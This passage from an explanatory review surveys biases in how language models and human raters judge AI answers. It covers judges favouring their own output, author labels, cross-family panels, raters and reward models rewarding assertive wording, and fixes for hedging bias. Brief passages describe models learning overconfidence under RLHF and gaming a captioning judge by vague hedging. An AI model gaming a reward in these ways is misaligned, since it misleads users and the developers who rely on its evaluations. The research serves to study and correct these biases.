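Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's answer. They began with comparisons in which the judge's own answer was wrong, or worse than the answer it was up against. For the same question, they found an answer by a third model that had also lost to that opponent, and had the judge compare the two. What counts as self-preference is then only the excess:

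excess = P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks the third model's worse answer).

They applied this correction to four earlier experiments, including those of Chen and colleagues and Panickssery and colleagues, covering 37,448 comparisons. On average, the correction removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The table shows some of the results. The middle column is the first column minus the excess.

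| Task and judge | Picks own worse answer (%) | Picks substitute (%) | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4 | 42.1 | 23.3 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0 | 42.7 | 19.3 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5 | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1 | 34.1 | 20.0 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 2 27B | 42.7 | 41.3 | 1.4 |
| General instructions, Gemma 2 9B | 43.5 | 20.6 | 22.9 |
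| General instructions, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 |
| XSUM summaries, GPT-4 | 47.2 | 70.0 | −22.8 |

The results for Qwen2.5-0.5B show why so much of the effect disappeared. The model picked its own worse answer about half of the time, and it picked the substitute about as often, so it was probably guessing. Without the substitute for comparison, its choices would have looked like heavy bias.

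The average understates the remaining effect for some judges. It seems to be the mean percentage reduction across 50 of the 54 results, excluding the four on news summaries. A judge that preferred the substitute to its own answer counts as a reduction of more than 100%, which offsets judges that kept much of their preference. In 28 of the 54 results, the excess remained positive and statistically significant. In those 28, an average of roughly a quarter of the original excess remained, and about half remained for Gemma 2 9B. The excess was often largest in the bigger Qwen and Llama models, which partly supports the finding that stronger models favor their own wrong answers. But the mathematics result for Qwen2.5-72B is based on only 20 wrong answers.

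The correction works only if the substitute is about as good as the judge's answer. Losing to the same opponent doesn't guarantee that, because one answer may lose narrowly and the other badly. To check this, Roytburg and colleagues compared the overall win rates of judges and the models supplying their substitutes, and found a correlation of 0.85. Their results were also consistent when they used only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the judge.

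The match is more doubtful for the news summaries. GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse, and GPT-4's substitutes came from models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which are much newer than GPT-4. The summaries these models lost with may still have been better than GPT-4's. The excess of −22.8 therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 is biased against its own summaries, and it is only weak evidence that GPT-4 isn't biased in favour of them.

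Reasoning before the verdict also looks less helpful after the correction. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B picked its own wrong answers 49.7% of the time without reasoning and 46.6% with it. When other models' wrong answers were substituted for its own, the rate fell from about 40% without reasoning to about 28% with it. The gap between the judge's own answers and the substitutes therefore doubled from 9.4 to 18.9 points, which suggests that reasoning helped this judge find mistakes in other models' work more than in its own. The comparison is rough because the two conditions used different numbers of wrong answers, 29 and 148. Results for other models were mixed.

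### Names attached to texts

In the experiments so far, the judge was not told who wrote each text. A label naming the author is a different cue, and it can be false.

Panickssery and colleagues added labels such as "GPT-4's summary" to the summaries in their preference test. The labels were correct in one version and swapped in the other.

| Judge and collection | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
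|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, XSUM | 0.705 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5, XSUM | 0.582 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail | 0.912 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5, CNN/DailyMail | 0.431 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

When the labels on XSUM summaries were swapped, GPT-4 gave its own summaries a score of 0.32, and therefore 0.68 to the summaries falsely labeled as its own. It preferred the falsely labeled summaries almost as strongly as it preferred its own when there were no labels.

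The labelling result is better evidence for recognition than the training experiment. The correct label barely changed GPT-4's preference for its own summaries, and the false label reversed it. If GPT-4 had preferred its unlabelled summaries only because they were better, the correct label should have strengthened that preference, and the false one should have had to overcome it. GPT-4 may have been guessing who wrote each summary, with the label then replacing its guess.

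On CNN/DailyMail the labels made little difference, so GPT-4's strong preference there came from the text itself. Llama 2's results are hard to explain. When the researchers added labels, its preference for its own summaries rose from about 0.5 to at least 0.82 on both collections, whether or not the labels were correct.

A judge may also favour the label "GPT-4" because the name suggests high quality, as "Harvard" does. GPT-4 was the strongest model in the experiment, so its name was also the most prestigious. GPT-3.5 slightly favoured its own name on XSUM, where a prestige bias should have made it favour GPT-4's, but the effect was much smaller. Showing the same labels to judges from other companies would help to separate the two explanations, since a preference for "GPT-4" that all judges share can't be self-preference.

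Judges tend to mark down text that is labelled only as machine-written, as they did with the short stories in *The Silent Judge* and the papers in the audit by Leysen and colleagues. A model could therefore favour unlabelled machine-written text but penalise the same text when it is labelled. An author who discloses the use of AI would then be penalised, while one who says nothing would keep any advantage.

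### Papers and feedback written by models

Pataranutaporn and colleagues had their judges rate economics papers written by language models. On a scale from 1 to 6, the GPT judge rated these papers about 0.5 points higher than papers from the top group of journals. That is more than the 0.39 points it added for an eminent man's name in a separate experiment with authors' names.

Self-preference can't be the whole explanation, because papers written by Claude scored highest with nearly all the judges, including models from other companies. Claude's papers may have been the best, or the judges may all favor Claude's writing style. A model can also invent results that are tidier than real data would be, and a judge that reads only the text can't check them.

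Researchers can still look for self-preference when all the judges agree on the best writer, by comparing how large a lead each judge gives that writer. Suppose judge A gives its own papers an average of 5.6 and judge B's papers 5.0, while judge B gives A's papers 5.4 and its own 5.2. Both judges score A's papers higher, but the lead is 0.6 in A's scores and only 0.2 in B's. The difference of 0.4 is the two judges' combined self-preference. Paper quality cancels out of this calculation, but so does any taste the judges share, so the calculation can't detect a bias towards machine-written papers in general.

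Human ratings can help detect that bias if researchers allow for the leniency that *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* found in model reviewers. A model that rates an AI-written paper a point higher than people do may also rate human-written papers a point higher. Researchers can conclude that it favours AI-written papers only if its ratings exceed human ratings by more for those papers than for human-written ones.

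The same question arises in education. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026) compared feedback from OpenAI's o1 and nine teaching assistants on 90 answers by programming students, who had to explain in plain English what a piece of code did. The teaching assistants wrote 270 messages and o1 wrote 90. Three of the researchers and a model then scored every message on five criteria, such as whether it pointed out a flaw without giving away the answer.

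The human experts rated o1's feedback higher on average than the assistants', although one assistant often wrote the best feedback. Much of o1's preference for its own feedback was therefore justified. But o1 also scored its own feedback higher than the experts did, which the researchers call a significant self-preference bias. As with AI-written papers, the size of the bias depends on how generously o1 scored the assistants' feedback.

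Two earlier experiments summarised in the paper illustrate the difficulty. Koutcheme and colleagues found that GPT-4 rated programming feedback from GPT-3.5 more favourably than human experts did. GPT-4 hadn't written that feedback, so the gap could be general leniency or a preference for a related model. GPT-4 then judged that 99% of its own feedback met all three criteria, compared with about 70% of GPT-3.5's. GPT-4 was the better model, so part of that difference is probably real. In the other experiment, by Scarlatos and colleagues, GPT-4's feedback on school mathematics received near-perfect scores, but GPT-4 was also the main evaluator, which the researchers suspected had inflated the scores.

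### Judges from other model families

An obvious remedy is to have a model from a different family grade the answers. Wataoka and colleagues suggest using a panel of models and giving less weight to any judge to which the text being graded is very familiar, but they didn't test this.

Averaging scores from a panel of judges reduces self-preference but doesn't remove it. If three models serve as judges and each adds 0.3 points only to its own answers, the average score for each of the three rises by 0.1 points. This doesn't favor any of the three over the others, but it puts a fourth model that isn't on the panel at a 0.1-point disadvantage. Excluding each judge from grading its own answers would fix this, as long as the remaining judges are equally strict.

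Neither approach corrects a bias that all the judges share. If all three judges add 0.2 points to any text written by a model, the average is inflated by the same amount, and a person competing with the models is at a 0.2-point disadvantage. The high scores for Claude's economics papers could be an example. The perplexity results also suggest how such a bias might arise, since models trained on similar text are likely to assign low perplexity to the same writing. Chen, Haldar and colleagues also warn that, in earlier research, model judges scored model-written feedback generously even when a different model had written it.

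Judges seem to have shown little favouritism towards other models from their own family on the tasks Roytburg and colleagues used. The substitutes in that study included models from the judge's family. If judges favoured those models' answers, removing them from the substitutes should have made the judges' preference for their own answers look larger, but the average excess rose only from about 2.0 to 2.3 percentage points. This suggests that a judge from another family may not be much more neutral than a different model from the same one.

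Changing the judge can also reduce accuracy. Chen, Wei and colleagues gave models pairs of mathematics answers in which only one was right. Qwen2.5-72B identified the right answer in 92.4% of its pairs, compared with 71.4% for Gemma 2 27B. The two models judged different pairs, because each model's set included its own answers. Even so, someone who replaced Qwen with Gemma to avoid self-preference could easily add more errors than they removed. The researchers recommend choosing a judge that is good at the task, which will often mean one of the models whose answers need grading.

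Developers could instead keep the stronger judge and disguise the writing, for example by having another model paraphrase every answer before grading. Panickssery and colleagues suggest hiding authorship in this way. Paraphrasing would remove some stylistic clues, but it would also give every answer the paraphrasing model's style, which may be more familiar to some judges than to others. It can also change the content, and may introduce errors into a mathematical proof or a piece of code.

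## Human raters who reward assertive answers

Wataoka and colleagues measured GPT-4's self-preference against human votes. This method works only if people usually vote for the better answer, which developers also assume when they train chatbots on people's preferences. But raters often can't easily check an answer, and a confident tone may persuade them that it is right.

### Crowdworkers and experts

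Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five language models summarise news articles, describe products and explain how to do everyday tasks. They gave the models a hidden instruction to respond either cautiously, as if they didn't know the topic, or authoritatively, as if they knew it well. They also collected baseline answers without such an instruction, and used two further instructions to vary the complexity of the language.

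Crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained any of seven kinds of error, including factual ones. Changing the tone might also change the number of real errors, so the researchers carefully checked 300 of the 1,500 answers and treated their own judgements as the expert ones. These are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error:

| Answers | Crowdworkers (%) | Experts (%) |
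|---|---|---|
| Less assertive | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Baseline | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| More assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |

Crowdworkers found more factual errors in the less assertive answers than in the baseline, while experts found fewer. In the more assertive answers, experts found errors about eleven times as often as crowdworkers did.

The expert figures come from few answers. They are consistent with 6 errors in 48 less assertive answers, 12 in 59 baseline answers and 14 in 57 more assertive ones, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that disagreement between the groups grew, by about 17 percentage points from the less assertive to the more assertive answers. Chance alone would produce a change that large about 3% of the time, by a rough calculation.

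The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Refusals are hard to rate for factual errors, so Hosking and colleagues left them out of the figures above. They report that including refusals doesn't change the conclusions much. But if the models mostly refused harder requests, the remaining cautious answers were to easier ones, which could partly explain why experts found fewer errors. The researchers also noticed that cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims.

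Unlike a counterfactual audit, this experiment changed the substance of the answers along with their tone. When asked for a sloe gin recipe, the cautious version of Cohere's Command 52B replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin. Crowdworkers who disliked such an answer may have been quicker to suspect factual errors in it. Crowdworkers similarly marked an answer as less factual when it responded to a different request, although their instructions were to judge the facts regardless of the request. This halo effect could explain some of the extra errors they reported in cautious answers and some of their trust in assertive ones.

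The crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay above £13 an hour suggests that they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair. That leaves little time to look up facts while checking two answers for seven kinds of error. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained raters with better incentives, but they didn't test this. Their experiment also can't show whether experts resist an assertive tone, because it uses the experts' own judgements as the truth.

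### Confident wording and internal certainty

Trusting assertive answers would be reasonable if models sounded sure only when they were likely to be right. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) compared how sure a model sounds with how likely it is to be right. GPT-4 judged whether political statements were true, explained each verdict and scored its own uncertainty. The researchers adjusted these scores to match how often statements turned out to be true, and used the result as the model's internal certainty. GPT-4o then wrote a more assertive and a less assertive version of each explanation. The researchers measured assertiveness with another copy of GPT-4o, which they had trained on human ratings.

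Internal certainty and assertiveness had a correlation of 0.064, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight line can predict from the other. Here that share is about 0.4%, so readers could learn almost nothing from the wording about how certain the model was. Readers usually can't see the internal score, so they lose a useful guide to whether the verdict is right. When 467 people in the United States rated the assertiveness of the explanations, their ratings had a correlation of 0.188 with internal certainty, or about 3.5% of the variation.

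The 0.064 correlation probably understates how well wording tracks certainty in ordinary use, because it includes the rewritten explanations. All three versions of an explanation have the same internal certainty, so the rewriting added differences in assertiveness that certainty couldn't predict. For the original explanations alone, the researchers report a rank correlation of 0.3, which would make assertiveness a weak guide to certainty but still of some use.

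The measure of certainty may also have lowered the correlation. The researchers describe it in one place as the model's confidence in its own verdict and in another as the probability that the statement is true. Under the second definition, a model that was sure a statement was false would have a certainty near 0, even though it had good reason to sound assertive.

### From ratings to a trained model

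People can't rate every answer that a model writes during training, so developers train a reward model to predict their preferences. A reward model reads a request and an answer and gives the answer a single score. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, describe the usual method, which uses pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. Training tries to make this quantity small:

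−log σ(*R*(preferred) − *R*(rejected)),

where *R* is the reward model's score and σ(*d*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives the preferred answer a 50% chance of winning. If the preferred answer scores one point more, its chance is 73%. Training therefore raises the score of anything that preferred answers tend to have in common, which could include a confident tone.

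The developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that RLHF causes overconfidence because raters reward confident answers and models learn to write them. The evidence is stronger for some parts of this explanation than for others.

People tend to give assertive answers higher ratings. In an experiment by Hosking and colleagues, the correlation between assertiveness and overall quality was 0.68, but the researchers couldn't tell whether assertiveness raised the quality ratings or good answers seemed more assertive. In their analysis of an earlier set of answers, refusing a request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect.

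Reward models also favour stated confidence. Leng and colleagues took two copies of the same answer and added a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one and a score of 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when the copied answer was the worse one in its original pair. But Leng and colleagues note that preference data generally lacks such scores, so the reward models probably didn't learn this from raters choosing between high and low scores. They may have generalised from raters' preference for confident wording, or learned from ordinary text that high scores are good.

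The last step has the best evidence. Leng and colleagues compared two language models before and after preference training, and found that afterwards the models mostly gave their own answers high confidence scores. To test whether the reward model was responsible, they retrained it to favour high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. A language model trained with this reward model stated confidence that matched its accuracy better than one trained on the same prompts with the ordinary reward model. For Llama 3 8B on school mathematics problems, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 6.44 percentage points smaller than with standard training, and accuracy was 2.73 points higher.

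Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Command 52B in answers rated equal in quality. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF makes answers more assertive, since the two models differ in many other ways.

These experiments don't show how the raters' judgments affect the reward model's scores for assertive answers. Researchers could test this by training two reward models on the same answers, one with ratings from people who had checked the facts and one with ratings from people who hadn't, and comparing how much each rewards an assertive tone.

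### Reward models and hedged answers

Stating a confidence score is unusual in conversation, whereas people often hedge, meaning that they use words such as "I think" or "probably" to express doubt. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on hedged answers to questions from four collections. They compared "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". They argue that a reward model able to do the task should rank the answers in this order:

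direct and correct ≥ hedged and correct ≥ hedged and wrong ≥ direct and wrong.

The reward models chose the correct answer over a wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often, on average, when the correct answer was hedged. In nearly all the results, they also preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. The exception was AllenAI's model on one collection, which preferred the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time.

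The researchers then tried to remove the bias without retraining the models. Inside a reward model, each answer becomes a long list of numbers, *h*, from which the model calculates its score. They averaged these lists for hedged and direct answers and used the difference to find the direction, *p*, in which hedging moves the list. They then removed that part from every answer:

*h*(corrected) = *h* − (*p* · *h*)*p*.

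For example, if *h* is a list of two numbers, (3, 4), and hedging affects only the first number, *p* is (1, 0) and the corrected list is (0, 4). The table shows the results before and after the correction. The last column averages the published figures for the four collections.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) | Hedged wrong answer preferred to direct wrong answer (%) |
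|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 → −3.6 | 34 → 46 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 → −1.5 | 5 → 60 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 23.1 → 1.8 | 13 → 64 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 22.6 → 0.5 | 26 → 70 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 27.1 → 0.8 | 5 → 60 |

The correction nearly eliminated the loss of accuracy, and average performance on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. But it also weakened a preference that Fein and colleagues consider correct. When the four newer models could identify the right answer, they favored its direct version over its hedged version 95% to 99% of the time, on average, before the correction, and only 63% to 72% of the time after it. The researchers didn't train a language model with the corrected scores, so it remains unknown whether the correction would make a chatbot express doubt more appropriately.

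*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias in a reward model may lead training to exploit another. It also cites evidence that models write longer answers when they are unsure, partly because they hedge more. A length penalty could therefore discourage hedging even if the reward model had no bias against it.

Some developers instead need to stop models from hedging too much. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains models to describe images, using a judge that compares the claims in different captions. A model could game this judge by being vague about everything, so the training penalizes excessive hedging. Longer captions are allowed more hedges, and each one over the limit multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges reduce it by about 39%. The penalty counts hedges without checking whether the model had good reason to be unsure.

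### Model judges and hedged answers

Model judges also mark down hedged answers, although they don't necessarily reward extra confidence. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five judges on 2,000 answers to factual questions. The judges saw a reference answer and had to decide whether each answer was correct. The researchers added phrases expressing certainty or doubt and had people check that the result sounded natural. The table shows how often each judge accepted correct answers written by GPT-4:

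| Judge | No added phrase (%) | Certainty added (%) | Doubt added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 |

Four judges accepted fewer correct answers when the answers expressed doubt, while GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more. None accepted more when the answers expressed certainty. In this test, the judges seem to have preferred plain statements to those with either kind of phrase added.

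When Llama 3 70B compared answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, it preferred GPT-4o's 58.6% of the time. After researchers added expressions of doubt to GPT-4o's answers, that fell to 22.8%. Some judges may have rejected answers beginning "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but…" because they seemed noncommittal. Even so, a developer comparing models would get misleading results. A judge with a reference answer has little need to rely on tone.

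Human judges did better than GPT-4o when they too had reference answers. Nine people, in three groups of three, used them to grade 100 of the answers. Their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers, 87.3% for answers with added certainty and 87.0% for those with added doubt, a difference of one judgement in 300. The test was too small to rule out an effect of a few points, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 10 points when doubt was added to the full set of answers. Having the reference answers may have protected these judges from the bias that Hosking and colleagues found in crowdworkers, who had to look facts up. The two experiments used different people and tasks, so comparing them can't show how much the reference answers helped.

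Later results for model judges are mixed. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), seven models scored answers to job interview questions, and all seven scored hedged answers lower than confident ones. The average difference was 0.74 points, and the largest was 1.30, from Llama 3.3 70B, the biggest model. Some of the confident answers were also more specific, which might reasonably earn them a higher score. For example, one hedged answer described the applicant as someone who enjoys breaking down complex issues and finding efficient solutions, while its confident counterpart described breaking problems into parts and applying efficient algorithms.

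By contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 almost always chose the hesitant correct answers over the confident wrong ones in the experiment by Yin and colleagues. But it probably knew most of the answers, so the result doesn't show how it would treat hedging in a research paper or an essay.

The prompt also affects how much a judge favours confident answers. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one answer in each pair sound more confident and compared three ways of prompting the judges. With the ordinary prompt, this moved the outcome towards the confident answer by 4 to 11 percentage points. The best method reduced the shift to at most 2 points, while the worst increased it to between 8 and 14. The paper suggests that the worst method gave judges too much opportunity to reward an assertive tone under criteria such as fluency and authority.

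*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that answer order barely affects current model judges, but that sentiment, authority cues and length still do. Researchers therefore need to test each new judge directly for hedging bias rather than assume it has faded along with order bias.

### Hedges that help people

Recent studies of people fit the older finding, but most of them measure whether people trust or follow a model's advice, not how they rate answers for training. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) finds this overreliance in more than one language. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people took a quiz while a person or a language model tried to influence their answers. The human persuaders used hedging terms about 40% more often than the models. The researchers think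 the models may plausibly have succeeded because people trust a confident style, but they didn't vary style separately. They also note that confidence can backfire when quiz-takers know the model is wrong.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) isolates tone better. It randomly assigns explanations a hedged, neutral or confident tone, whether or not they contain an error, by swapping words such as "might" and "definitely". This avoids the problem with the sloe gin answer, where the recipe changed along with the tone.

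Hedging can help people if a model hedges where it is likely to be wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) measured how often people accepted what an AI partner said at each turn of a shared task. The researchers knew which turns were wrong and added hedges only to those. Acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct turns did not change significantly (79% to 74%).

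The benefit disappeared when the model's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went. This method flagged 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones. Acceptance fell by 15.8 percentage points on the wrong turns it flagged and by 18.4 points on correct turns overall. Neither change was statistically significant, but their similar sizes suggest that the hedges made people more doubtful without helping them tell correct turns from wrong ones. Training a model simply to hedge more often could have the same effect.

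A model therefore needs training that rewards doubt only when doubt is justified. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) does this with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns it an average of *p* − λ(1 − *p*). That is more than 0 only when

*p* > λ/(1 + λ).

With λ = 1, the model should answer when it has more than a 50% chance of being right. With λ = 100, which the paper suggests for medical diagnosis, it should answer only when that chance is above about 99%. But developers can use this rule only where they can check the answers.

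For other questions, Leng and colleagues propose adjusting the reward model's score according to the confidence that the language model states:

adjusted reward = *r* + 2(*r* − average)(*s* − 0.5),

where *r* is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, the average is a running average of recent scores, and *s* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 2. An answer that scores 3 earns 3.8 if the model states a confidence of 0.9, but only 2.2 if it states 0.1. An answer that scores 1 earns 0.2 with high confidence and 1.8 with low confidence.

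The adjustment made stated confidence more accurate in experiments and doesn't require anyone to check the answers. However, it uses a high reward score as a sign that an answer is good. If the reward model has learned from raters to favour an assertive tone, a wrong answer in that tone can score above average, and the adjustment will then reward the language model for stating high confidence in it.
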